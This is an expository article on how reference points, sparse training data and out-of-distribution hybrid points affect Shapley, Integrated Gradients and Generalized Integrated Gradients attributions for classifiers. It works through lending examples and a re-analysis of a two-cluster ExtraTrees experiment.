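# How sparse and out-of-distribution reference samples affect feature attributions for classifiers

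## Feature attributions, reference points and the paths between them

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, and most classifiers do this by computing a score. A bank's loan classifier takes an applicant's income, debts and years in work and returns a score for the class "will default", either as a probability or as log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability). A feature attribution explains one such score by dividing it among the features. It might attribute an increase of 0.20 in a rejected applicant's predicted risk to a short work history and a decrease of 0.05 to a good income. Developers use attributions to find faults in models, and regulation adds to the demand for them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) mentions the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's adverse action notices, in which American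 lenders tell applicants why they were refused credit.

Two widely used approaches compare the applicant with a reference point. Shapley attributions switch the features one at a time from their reference values to the applicant's, while Integrated Gradients (IG) moves all the features together in small steps. In both approaches, the attributions depend on the choice of reference point.

### Why an attribution needs a reference point

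Two years of employment is a short work history only in comparison with a longer one. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the general point in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far each feature is responsible for an output makes no sense until one specifies what the input should have been instead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients (IG) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this need to the way people ordinarily assign blame, which involves considering how things would have gone without the cause.

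Attributions depend on the reference point even for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the features. Chen and colleagues note that the obvious attribution to a feature, its coefficient times its value, implicitly compares that value with zero. In one of their examples, the features are height, weight and gender. If the model codes men as 0, a man's gender receives an attribution of 0. If it codes men as 1, with the coefficients adjusted so that everybody's score stays the same, his gender receives −10.

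The explained point, $x$, is the input whose score needs explaining. The method compares it with the reference point, $x'$, which many papers call a baseline. For both Shapley attributions and IG, the attributions $\phi_i$ add up to the difference between the scores of $x$ and $x'$. This property is called efficiency, or completeness.

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Suppose the classifier gives the rejected applicant a default probability of 0.70 and a typical approved applicant 0.20. With the approved applicant as the reference point, the attributions add up to 0.50. With a borderline applicant at 0.60 as the reference point, they add up to only 0.10, and a feature's large attribution may fall to zero or change sign. Efficiency fixes only the total, so passing an efficiency check is weak evidence that the individual attributions are good.

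The reference point can be chosen deliberately. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) suggests comparing a refused applicant with a reference point that has the same age and the same values for anything else the applicant cannot change. Features with equal values in both points receive zero attribution, so the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to features the applicant can change, such as a missing high school diploma. Similarly, *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) explains house prices by comparing each house with one similar, real house. Swapping the two houses reverses the sign of every attribution but keeps its size.

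Often no single reference point is compelling, so analysts average the attributions over many points, called the reference sample (or background data in the SHAP software). They draw this sample from a reference population, such as all past applicants or only the approved ones. Efficiency still holds, with the average score over the reference sample in place of $f(x')$. The choice of sample can change the attributions considerably. Xu and colleagues explained a house-price model (a regression model, but the arithmetic is the same) using all the training data as the reference sample, and a house's grade was prominent in the attributions. When they replaced the sample with a summary of the same data, made by clustering, floor area became prominent.

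### Shapley attributions: one feature at a time

Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In attribution, features take the place of members. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ features and $S$ a subset without feature $i$. Write $f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})$ for the score of an input that has the explained point's values for the features in $S$ and the reference point's values for all the others. With a single reference point, the attribution to feature $i$ is

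$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[f\big(x_{S\cup\{i\}};\, x'_{N\setminus (S\cup\{i\})}\big) - f\big(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S}\big)\Big].$$

The square bracket holds the change in score when feature $i$ switches from its reference value to its explained value, after the features in $S$ have switched. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are put in a random order. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ meet this condition, because there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the members of $S$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the features after $i$ (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

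The formula is equivalent to switching the features one by one from their values in $x'$ to their values in $x$, crediting each feature with the change in score when it is switched, and averaging these credits over all possible orders. Within any one order, the changes add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ because each switch starts from the score at which the previous one ended. The average therefore satisfies efficiency too.

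With two features, the reference point and the explained point sit at opposite corners of a rectangle, and the two orders in which the features can be changed are the two paths along its edges. With $n$ features, the rectangle becomes a box with $2^n$ corners, and each of the $n!$ orders is a path of $n$ edges between the two points. The other corners are hybrid points, which take some feature values from the explained point and the rest from the reference point. If two applicants differ in all of ten features, 3,628,800 paths run between them through 1,022 hybrid points. In practice, software samples some of the orders or exploits the model's structure.

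### Integrated Gradients: all features together

IG takes the straight line from reference point to explained point. Its attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

At each $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, every feature has moved a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from its reference value to its input value. The partial derivative for feature $i$ is the rate at which the score changes when only that feature changes. IG averages this rate along the line and multiplies it by the feature's total change, $x_i - x'_i$. Efficiency follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the partial derivatives, each multiplied by its feature's total change, sum to the derivative of the score with respect to $\alpha$, which integrates to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan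 and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

IG follows the diagonal through the interior of the box. It uses one path where Shapley uses $n!$, and if the two inputs differ in at least two features, the diagonal passes through no hybrid point. However, IG requires a model with usable derivatives, and a decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps. *Generalized* Integrated Gradients (GIG) extends IG to handle such models. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) compares GIG with Shapley attributions.

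### The smaller of two numbers

A small example shows how much the two methods can differ. Suppose a lender's score for "will repay" is $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ measures income and $x_2$ collateral in some convenient unit. The score rises from 0 at the reference point $(0,0)$ to 1 at the explained point $(5,1)$, so each method divides a total of 1 between the two features.

Along the diagonal, the inputs have the form $(5\alpha, \alpha)$. Collateral is the smaller number throughout, so a small increase in income doesn't change the score, while a small increase in collateral raises it by the same amount. IG therefore attributes 0 to income and 1 to collateral.

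Shapley has two orders to average:

| Order of switching | Score at the hybrid point | Credit to income | Credit to collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then collateral | min(5, 0) = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Collateral, then income | min(0, 1) = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IG credits collateral because it is the bottleneck. Shapley values split the credit equally because neither feature changes the output alone, so whichever switches last gets the credit, and each is last half the time. Sundararajan and colleagues work through the same function at the point $(1,3)$, find the same pattern and call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

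Sundararajan and Najmi use exactly the numbers above but mistakenly print Shapley attributions of 2.5 and −1.5. By the paper's own definition, an absent feature takes its reference value, here 0, so each attribution should be 0.5. The printed figures result only if an absent feature is left out of the minimum altogether, so that income alone scores 5. Income then gains 5 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second, while collateral gains 1 if it enters first and loses 4 if it enters second. Deleting a feature and setting it to a reference value are different operations, but they are easy to confuse.

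The methods also differ on smooth functions, though less dramatically. For the cube of the sum, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with the same two points, the total to divide is 216. The derivative is the same for both features everywhere, so IG divides the total in proportion to how far each feature moves, five to one, which gives 180 and 36. Shapley also uses the scores at the hybrid points, which are 125 at $(5,0)$ and 1 at $(0,1)$. The first feature adds 125 or 215 depending on the order, which averages to 170, and the second feature gets the remaining 46. The paper's figures for this example are correct.

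The two methods differ in the size of their steps. Sundararajan and Najmi show this by splitting each feature's change into many small steps and applying Shapley's procedure as if each step were a separate feature. As the steps shrink, a path that takes them in random order stays closer to the diagonal, and for a smooth function the attributions approach those of IG. Mathematics does not determine which step size is right. They also prove that each method is unique, but under different requirements. For IG, these include proportionality, the rule behind the five-to-one split above. For Shapley with a single reference point, they include the rule that if the score never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its attribution. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites counterexamples to the original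 form of the claim that IG is unique and supplies replacements.

### Interventional and conditional Shapley

Interventional Shapley extends the one-at-a-time procedure to a whole reference sample. It switches features from their reference values to the explained values and averages the resulting changes in the model's output over all orders and all reference points, even when the combined values are unlikely to occur together. Conditional Shapley fills in the missing features only from data that match the known features. If the known feature is an age of 60, it uses only the work histories of 60-year-olds.

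Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. They show that for a linear model the interventional attribution is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average in the reference data. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by both methods, and reset the top features one after another to their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because for a linear model the interventional attribution equals the change in log-odds from resetting a feature to its average, so its ranking was almost certain to do better. A linear model also can't test what happens at odd hybrid points,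 since its weights are the same everywhere. In a second test, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking recovered more of the true genes.

Interventional and conditional Shapley values can differ widely in practice. For one house of 1,360 square feet, Xu and colleagues found that floor area lowered the predicted price by 97,000 dollars under the interventional version and 316,000 under the conditional one. Conditional Shapley values can assign importance to features the model never uses. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown, so analysts must approximate it. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used software for tree models, default to the interventional version, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature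 Importance* (2026).

### Leaving the data

An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. This can be true of any point at which an attribution method evaluates the model, and for different reasons.

A reference point may itself be out-of-distribution. One example is an applicant with zero in every field, including age. Another is a reference point that uses the average of a column coding men as 0 and women as 1, since that average describes nobody. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero vector as the reference point for text models, though they concede that it is not a valid input. They want a reference point that carries no signal and scores near zero, not necessarily a typical one.

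Hybrid points can be out-of-distribution even when both endpoints are real people. For example, suppose one endpoint is a 60-year-old who has worked for forty years and the other is a 20-year-old who has never had a job. One hybrid is a 60-year-old who has never had a job, which is unusual. The other is a 20-year-old who has worked for forty years, which is impossible. The classifier still returns a score for the impossible hybrid, and interventional Shapley uses that score.

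The diagonal between these two applicants looks safer because its midpoint is a 40-year-old who has worked for twenty years, but it takes a yes-or-no feature such as home ownership through 0.5. It also crosses the gap if applicants fall into two clusters with almost nobody in between. If the reference point itself lies outside the data, so does the early part of the line, as Sarpong and Commey illustrate with a reference point of zero. If the explained point is a photograph and the reference point is a black image, the diagonal consists of darkened copies of the photograph, and the hybrid points are patchworks of photograph and black pixels. The patchworks are probably the stranger inputs, but the darkened copies may not resemble the training images either.

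This matters because training does little to constrain a model's output in regions with few or no examples. The model extrapolates there, and a few sparse training points (isolated examples in an otherwise nearly empty region) can change its output substantially.

Researchers disagree on whether evaluating the classifier on out-of-distribution inputs counts against a method. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that interventional Shapley often creates impossible combinations of feature values, and that the attributions may mislead when features are strongly correlated. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) counters that behaviour off the data is part of what an interventional quantity measures, not an approximation error. That seems right as a point about definitions, but the applicant has little use for knowing how the classifier would treat a 20-year-old with forty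 years' experience.

### Changing the model and changing the comparison

New data can affect an attribution in two ways. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the model is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the explained point is $(1,1)$, and only the reference changes. With $(0,0)$ as the reference point, both IG and Shapley give each feature 0.5. With $(1,0)$, both give 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second feature differs between the reference point and the explained point. A reference sample containing both points gives the average, 0.25 for the first feature and 0.75 for the second.

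If $(0,0)$ remains the only reference point but new training points lead the model to learn $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, the attributions become 1 and 0. The explained point still scores 1, and the attributions still add up to 1, as they did with every choice of reference point above. Someone who saw only the attributions could not tell whether the model or the reference sample had changed.

Adding training points changes the model, so the score can change at the explained point, at the reference points, at the hybrid points and along the diagonal, even far from the new examples. Adding reference points changes the comparison but not the model's score at any input. It introduces new boxes and diagonals and shifts the average score from which the attributions start. In the linear formula $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, with the reference sample held fixed, training data affect $\beta_i$, while reference points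 affect $\mu_i$. For example, if 99 reference applicants have an average income of 40,000 dollars and one who earns 1,040,000 is added, the average rises to 50,000. The attribution to income then changes for every applicant the bank explains, although their scores stay the same.

The two effects are easy to confuse because analysts often draw the reference sample from the training data. If they add a training row, retrain the model and redraw the sample, that one row can have both effects. To separate them, analysts have to either retrain the model with the same reference sample or change the reference sample without retraining the model.

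## The two-cluster experiment: adding 25, 100 and 200 training points

*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) compares interventional Shapley with GIG on a classifier trained on progressively more data. The reference sample stayed fixed, so any change in the attributions had to come from the model. At the start, both methods divided the credit about equally between two features. With 200 extra training points, interventional Shapley gave one feature about six times as much credit as the other, while GIG's division had changed much less.

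### The data and the classifier

The experiment starts with 300 points drawn around (0,0) and 300 around (1,1). Both clusters are Gaussian (bell-shaped), with spreads of 2/5 and 1/5 along axes turned by 45 degrees. Because both centres lie on the line $x_2 = x_1$, a point with a high value of feature 1 usually also has a high value of feature 2. A formula specifies the true probability of the class at every position. The example was designed to show a difference between the two methods.

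The 600 points leave large parts of the plane almost empty. If the spreads are standard deviations, the density is about 600 points per unit of area at each cluster's centre, but only about half a point at (1,0) and (0,1). These are the hybrid points for a comparison between the two centres. The straight line between the centres stays at least 0.7 away from both.

The classifier was an ExtraTreesClassifier, which averages the class probabilities from many decision trees. Each tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until the input reaches a "leaf" that determines its score. Most tree-building methods search for the threshold that best separates the classes, but extremely randomized trees draw a random threshold for each candidate feature and keep the best of these.

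The paper does not report the experiment's tree settings, but scikit-learn's defaults would make the classifier very sensitive to isolated examples. According to the documentation for *sklearn.ensemble.ExtraTreesClassifier*, the default is 100 trees with no depth limit and leaves as small as one training example, and every tree trains on all the data. One training point in an empty region can then determine the score for a sizeable area around it in all 100 trees.

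The explained points are 20 points on the line $x_2 = x_1$. Comparing each with all 600 reference points gives 12,000 pairs. The clusters are symmetrical about the same line, so a classifier that treated the two features alike would give both features roughly equal attributions. Lopsided attributions mean the classifier treats the features differently somewhere along the paths.

### How GIG explains a tree

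Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, keep IG's straight line and credit a tree's jumps directly. Their method begins by listing every threshold in every tree. The line from $x'$ to $x$ crosses a threshold $t$ on feature $i$ at

$$\alpha = \frac{t - x'_i}{x_i - x'_i},$$

provided that this fraction lies between 0 and 1. At each crossing, GIG subtracts the score just before the threshold from the score just after it and credits the difference to the feature on which the tree splits. Since the score is constant between crossings, these credits add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and efficiency holds.

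Many lenders' models combine trees with neural networks, so the score also changes smoothly between jumps. GIG applies ordinary IG to the smooth part and adds the result to the credit from the jumps. *Introducing Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG)* (Budzik, 2020) applies the method to a lending model that uses a neural network to combine four boosted-tree models and two other neural networks. The credit for a jump has to come from the difference between the scores on either side, as in the original definition, or the attributions would not add up. Budzik mistakenly writes that it comes from their average.

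Suppose a lender uses a single decision tree to predict the probability of repayment. An applicant with income below 4 scores 0.2. Above that threshold, the score is 0.5 if collateral is below 7 and 0.9 if it is above. The line from the reference point (0,0) to the explained point (10,10) crosses the income threshold at $\alpha = 0.4$, where the score jumps by 0.3, and the collateral threshold at $\alpha = 0.7$, where it jumps by 0.4. GIG therefore attributes 0.3 to income and 0.4 to collateral.

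Interventional Shapley attributes 0.5 to income and 0.2 to collateral. It also includes the order in which collateral is switched first. Switching collateral changes nothing while income is still 0, so in that order the whole 0.7 is attributed to income.

When the line crosses thresholds for several features at exactly the same place, GIG has no order in which to credit them. It looks at the scores in all the regions that meet there ($2^k$ regions for $k$ features) and divides the jump by the Shapley formula. Moving the collateral threshold in the example shows the effect:

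| Collateral threshold | GIG: income | GIG: collateral | Shapley: income | Shapley: collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In this tree, GIG is less stable than the Shapley method, even though it follows a straight path. A small change in one threshold reverses the order in which the path crosses the two splits and more than halves the attribution to income. The Shapley attributions don't change, because the scores at the four corners stay the same. A forest should show less of this instability than a single tree, because averaging over many trees and reference points smooths out much of it.

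With continuous features, the line rarely crosses the thresholds of two or more features at exactly the same point. In the models that Merrill and colleagues studied, no more than a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one feature. Shared crossings can be the norm when features are binary. If every feature is coded 0 or 1 and every tree splits halfway between the two values, the line crosses all the thresholds at $\alpha = 0.5$, and GIG gives exactly the Shapley attributions. Ward and colleagues count this as an advantage of GIG over other straight-line methods, since Shapley's formula was designed for games in which each player either joins or stays out. In an ExtraTrees model, GIG usually wouldn't match the Shapley attributions exactly, because the thresholds are random.

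In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022), Feng, Zhou and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo write that GIG merely applies Shapley at the jumps and is "not particularly novel". Merrill and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They reply that only a handful of features ever meet at one jump, so the calculation takes little compute even for a model with hundreds of inputs, and that their axioms leave no arbitrary choices. Applying Shapley at each jump also differs from applying it to the whole change from reference point to explained point, as the lender's tree shows.

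### The results, step by step

The authors began with the classifier trained on the 600 clustered points alone. Both interventional Shapley and GIG credited the two features about equally.

They then added 25 uniformly scattered training points, which made up 4% of the enlarged training set, and retrained the classifier. Both methods' attributions shifted towards feature 1, but GIG's shifted less. With 100 added points, or 14% of the training set, interventional Shapley's attribution to feature 1 was more than twice its attribution to feature 2. With 200 points, or 25%, the ratio reached about 6. GIG's ratio stayed fairly stable throughout.

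The ratio makes the last step look larger than it is. If both attributions are positive, a ratio of 2 gives feature 1 about 67% of the total, and a ratio of 6 gives it about 86%. That increase is only slightly larger than the one from an equal split to 67%. The largest effect also required 200 points, which are spread thinly but are too many to count as a few stray examples. The shift was much smaller with 25 points, which is closer to what a developer would think of as a handful of outliers.

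Interventional Shapley's attributions changed more than GIG's because the method uses the scores at hybrid points. Many of these points lie in regions with almost no other training data, so the new training points strongly affected the scores there. GIG's attributions changed a little because retraining also changes the scores along the straight lines.

The uniform points were added only to the training set. The reference sample was the original 600 points in every run, so explained points were never compared with the added points. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when someone adds unusual cases to the reference sample.

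That distinction also limits what GIG's stability shows, because the uniform points were added only to the training data. If they had also been in the reference sample, they would have carried 4% of the weight in the average in the run with 25 points and 25% in the run with 200. Some of the straight lines would then have started near (1,0) or (0,1), and GIG would have used the classifier's scores in those regions too.

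### What the authors concluded

Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the paths that interventional Shapley follows, which lead away from the training data and so are more likely to pass through regions where the model had little training data. They recommend the straight line unless there is a reason to prefer another path, because it almost always stays closer to the data. They add that they are not arguing that one algorithm is better than the other.

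The experiment measures consistency rather than accuracy. The uniform points gave the classifier information about regions where it previously had almost none. The steady growth of the Shapley ratio suggests that the class probability in those regions depends mainly on feature 1, and that the classifier gradually learned this. If so, the classifier trained on 800 points is probably a better model of the whole plane, and the shift in the Shapley attributions reflects what it learned. GIG's attributions changed less because the classifier's scores near the clusters changed less. That stability is useful to someone studying how the classifier treats ordinary inputs, while the Shapley attributions are more useful to an auditor who wants to know how it would treat unusual combinations of feature values.

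GIG's stability also came partly from its design. One of Merrill and colleagues' axioms, "insensitive to remote change", requires attributions to depend only on the scores in the immediate neighbourhood of the path. If retraining changes the scores only in an empty corner, the GIG attributions for any line that avoids that corner cannot change. Interventional Shapley violates the axiom because it uses hybrid points. The axiom guarantees GIG's stability only against changes far from the lines. The experiment showed that, for this classifier, retraining did not change the scores along the lines enough to upset the balance between the features.

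Merrill and colleagues also claim that GIG is the only method that satisfies their full set of axioms. This supports GIG less than it seems to, because someone who cares about the model's behaviour at hybrid points has no reason to accept the axiom about remote change. The proof also relies on the uniqueness of IG for smooth models, so it may be affected by the counterexamples that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite against the original form of that uniqueness claim.

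### How far the result carries

The experiment uses only two features, so it is easy to follow, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a model with dozens. As features are added, the number of hybrid points grows exponentially, but each training point also affects a smaller part of the space. The effect could therefore be stronger or weaker in a realistic model.

The effect of the added points also depends on the classifier. Under the default settings, extremely randomized trees keep splitting until they have isolated any point whose class differs from its neighbours'. A model with shallow trees, or with a minimum number of examples in each leaf, would change less when 25 scattered points are added. A neural network would extrapolate differently.

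A more serious gap is that the authors show no results from repeated draws of the uniform points. They also don't give the range over which they scattered them. If the range was a square of side 3 around the clusters, the 25 points would have averaged fewer than three per unit of area, and very few would have fallen near either empty corner. Each point's class is also partly random unless the true probability there is 0 or 1, and fully grown trees reproduce whatever class they are given. With another draw, the shift at 25 points might have been larger, smaller or in the other direction. The results with 100 and 200 points are more trustworthy because they continue the same trend with more data, but they also lack error bars.

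Ward and colleagues also chose a class probability on which the methods would disagree, but the methods agree on many other functions. Ward and colleagues prove that the attributions are the same when the model is a sum of functions of single features and products of two features. Feng and colleagues extend this to products of any number of different features. The attributions can differ when the interactions are slightly more complicated, as in $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$. With (0,0) as the reference point and (1,1) as the explained point, Feng and colleagues' formulas give each feature 1/2 under Shapley, but give $x_1$ 1/3 and $x_2$ 2/3 under IG.

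Feng and colleagues also ran simulations whose results seem at first to contradict the two-cluster experiment. They generated 10,000 examples from a known function, trained neural networks on them, and compared Shapley with IG at 100 explained points, using the middle of the data as the reference point. They did this for a function of five features without interactions and for one of eight features with several kinds of interaction. They judged the differences "not excessively big" and the choice therefore a matter of convenience, and they recommend Shapley as more generally applicable because IG cannot handle trees.

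However, Feng and colleagues drew every feature independently and uniformly from −1 to 2, so even unusual hybrid points have training examples nearby. Ward and colleagues put nearly all their data along one line. The two studies are compatible if the methods diverge mainly in gaps in the data, and real data usually have many gaps because their features are correlated. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in the model, the functions and the number of features.

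Finally, the experiment's three authors had a commercial interest in the outcome. All three co-wrote the original five-author GIG paper, which came from ZestFinance and cites two of the company's patent applications on related methods. ZestFinance became Zest AI in October 2019 and, as Fortune (2020) reports, sells banks and credit unions software for building and managing lending models. Six months before the experiment appeared, Budzik, the company's chief technology officer, had promoted GIG as a way to make complex models "safe to use" in credit decisions. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and the set-up is simple enough for an independent group to repeat with many random draws, several kinds of model and a class probability not chosen to favour either method.

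## Why the two methods reacted differently: a calculation by hand

In the two-cluster experiment, scattered training points moved the interventional Shapley attributions far towards feature 1, while GIG's attributions changed little. A calculation with four scores reproduces the Shapley shift. Repeating the calculation with the formula that generated the classes shows that the shift improved the attributions.

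### Four corner scores

The calculation uses one reference point, (0,0), and one explained point, (1,1), which are the centres of the two clusters. Suppose the classifier gives them scores of 0 and 1, and let $a$ and $b$ be its scores at the hybrid points (1,0) and (0,1).

If feature 1 switches first, the score goes from 0 to $a$, so feature 1 receives $a$. If it switches second, the score goes from $b$ to 1, and feature 1 receives $1-b$. Averaging the two orders, and doing the same for feature 2, gives

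$$\phi_1 = \frac{1+a-b}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1+b-a}{2}.$$

The attributions depend on $a$ and $b$ only through the gap $a-b$. If the classifier gives both corners the same score, each feature receives half, whatever that score is. If $a$ then rises by 0.2, feature 1 gains 0.1 and feature 2 loses 0.1.

When feature 1 receives $r$ times as much as feature 2, the gap must be $(r-1)/(r+1)$. The ratios in the experiment therefore correspond to these gaps:

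| Classifier | Ratio | Feature 1's share | Gap $a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 clustered points | about 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 points added | 2 | 0.67 | 1/3 |
| 200 points added | 6 | 0.86 | 5/7 |

This calculation is idealised, so 1/3 and 5/7 are not measured scores. The experiment averaged over 600 reference points, and the ratios Ward and colleagues report are the highest among their 20 explained points. The simplification probably matters little, because the explained points all belong to the class that dominates around (1,1). Comparisons with that cluster therefore involve small score differences, and most of the credit comes from comparisons with the cluster around (0,0).

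The calculation for the straight line uses neither $a$ nor $b$, and the line runs through a region with many training points. If the clusters' spreads are standard deviations, there are about 250 training points per unit of area even at the midpoint between the centres, compared with about half a point at the empty corners. Scattering 200 more points over a square of side 3 would add 22 per unit of area everywhere, increasing the density by 9% at the midpoint and more than fortyfold at the corners.

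### The same calculation on the true function

Ward and colleagues drew each point's class from a known probability, which in simplified form is

$$P(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\!\Big(8\big[x_1+x_2-1+(4x_1-2)^{11}\big]\Big).$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, so the probability is close to 0 when the expression in square brackets is well below zero and close to 1 when it is well above. The last term is −2,048 at $x_1=0$ and +2,048 at $x_1=1$. Both values are much larger in magnitude than anything feature 2 can contribute, so the probability is effectively 0 at (0,0) and (0,1), and effectively 1 at (1,0) and (1,1). So $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the Shapley attributions for the true function are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

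Along the diagonal, by contrast, IG gives the two features almost equal attributions, which numerical integration puts at 0.503 for feature 1 and 0.497 for feature 2. At a point where both features equal $t$, the partial derivative for feature 1 is the one for feature 2 multiplied by $1+44(4t-2)^{10}$. About nine-tenths of the rise in probability happens between $t=0.41$ and $t=0.59$, where this factor is within 0.3% of 1.

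Both methods started with an equal split, which was almost exactly right for the straight line but wrong by 0.5 for Shapley. The extra training data reduced the Shapley error to about 0.33 and then 0.14. Ward and colleagues describe the original classifier's extrapolation into the empty corners as reasonable, but by their own formula it produced the least accurate Shapley attributions of the series.

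The Shapley attributions changed because the classifier had improved at the inputs where the Shapley method evaluates it, so their sensitivity does not mean they were wrong. The same sensitivity would be harmful if the new data were bad. A few mislabelled points near (1,0) would lower $a$, and the attributions would be off by half that amount.

### When the two methods agree

The two methods differ widely on the true function but agree on many others. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) explains that when both endpoints are fixed, efficiency fixes the total attribution, so changing the path can only move credit from one feature to another. This can happen only if the features interact. In a sum of one-feature functions, each partial derivative depends only on its own feature, so every path gives the same attributions.

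For two features, the difference between the methods has a simple form. The interaction at a point is the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$, the rate at which feature 1's effect grows as feature 2 rises. The diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1) cuts the square into two triangles. Let $I_{\text{upper}}$ and $I_{\text{lower}}$ be the interaction added up over the triangles above and below it. Then

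$$\phi_1^{\text{Shapley}}-\mathrm{IG}_1=\tfrac12\big(I_{\text{upper}}-I_{\text{lower}}\big).$$

The methods differ because Shapley moves feature 1 once along the bottom edge and once along the top. Compared with the diagonal, the bottom edge leaves out the interaction in the lower triangle, and the top edge adds the interaction in the upper one. The methods agree when the two triangles contain equal amounts of interaction. In the true function above, the amounts are 0.497 and −0.497, so the two differences from the diagonal add up instead of cancelling.

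If the interaction is constant, the triangles contain equal amounts because they have equal areas. Ward and colleagues use this symmetry, with Stokes's theorem, to prove that Shapley and the straight line agree on every function of the form

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,x_i x_j.$$

With more than two features, they pair each order of switching with its reverse, and the deviations from the straight line cancel.

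For the product $x_1x_2$, let the features move from $(r_1,r_2)$ to $(s_1,s_2)$. Switching feature 1 first changes the product by $(s_1-r_1)r_2$, and switching it second changes the product by $(s_1-r_1)s_2$. The Shapley value of feature 1 is the average of the two, $(s_1-r_1)(r_2+s_2)/2$. On the straight line, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which moves steadily from $r_2$ to $s_2$ and so averages $(r_2+s_2)/2$. Multiplying this average by $s_1-r_1$ gives the same value as Shapley.

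*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) had proved a stronger theorem nine years earlier. It shows that the two methods give the same attributions if and only if the function is a sum of one-feature functions and products of any number of different features. In the paper's example, a firm's spending on an imported good is the quantity times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Both methods attribute 8.58 of this to quantity, 62.33 to price and 15.08 to the exchange rate. A cruder method, which multiplies each change by the derivative at the final values, gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 rather than 86.

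These theorems guarantee that the methods agree in some cases, so agreement in those cases proves nothing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares IG with interventional Shapley on a linear classifier, finds identical rankings, and rightly treats this only as a check that the code works. The methods do diverge on a small neural network.

One source of divergence in neural networks is the function $\max(x_1,x_2)$, which Feng and colleagues single out because it arises naturally from ReLU units, the standard building blocks that output zero for negative inputs. With (0,0) as the reference point, IG gives the whole score to whichever feature is larger. (The paper prints the condition for feature 1 as $x_1+x_2>0$, but it should be $x_1>x_2$.) The attributions can therefore reverse when the explained point barely moves:

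| Explained point | IG: feature 1 | IG: feature 2 | Shapley: feature 1 | Shapley: feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| (0.9, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Here IG is the unstable method, although nothing about the model or the reference point has changed.

### The locality axiom

Much of GIG's stability comes from the axiom of insensitivity to remote change. For any function $f$ and any path, Merrill and colleagues require an open region around the path such that every function that agrees with $f$ throughout that region receives the same attributions. The printed definition is slightly too strong because it asks for agreement only on some open subset of the region. The empty set is an open subset, and all functions agree on it, so they would all have to receive the same attributions. The definition should also require the subset to contain the path.

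Removing the eleventh-power term from the true function shows the axiom's effect. The remaining function, $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(8[x_1+x_2-1])$, differs from the true function by less than 0.002 anywhere on the diagonal. IG gives each feature 0.5, almost the same as before. But the simplified function equals 0.5 at both empty corners, so Shapley also gives each feature 0.5, where it previously gave feature 1 the entire attribution. The 600 clustered points provide little evidence for choosing between the two functions, because few of them lie where the functions differ.

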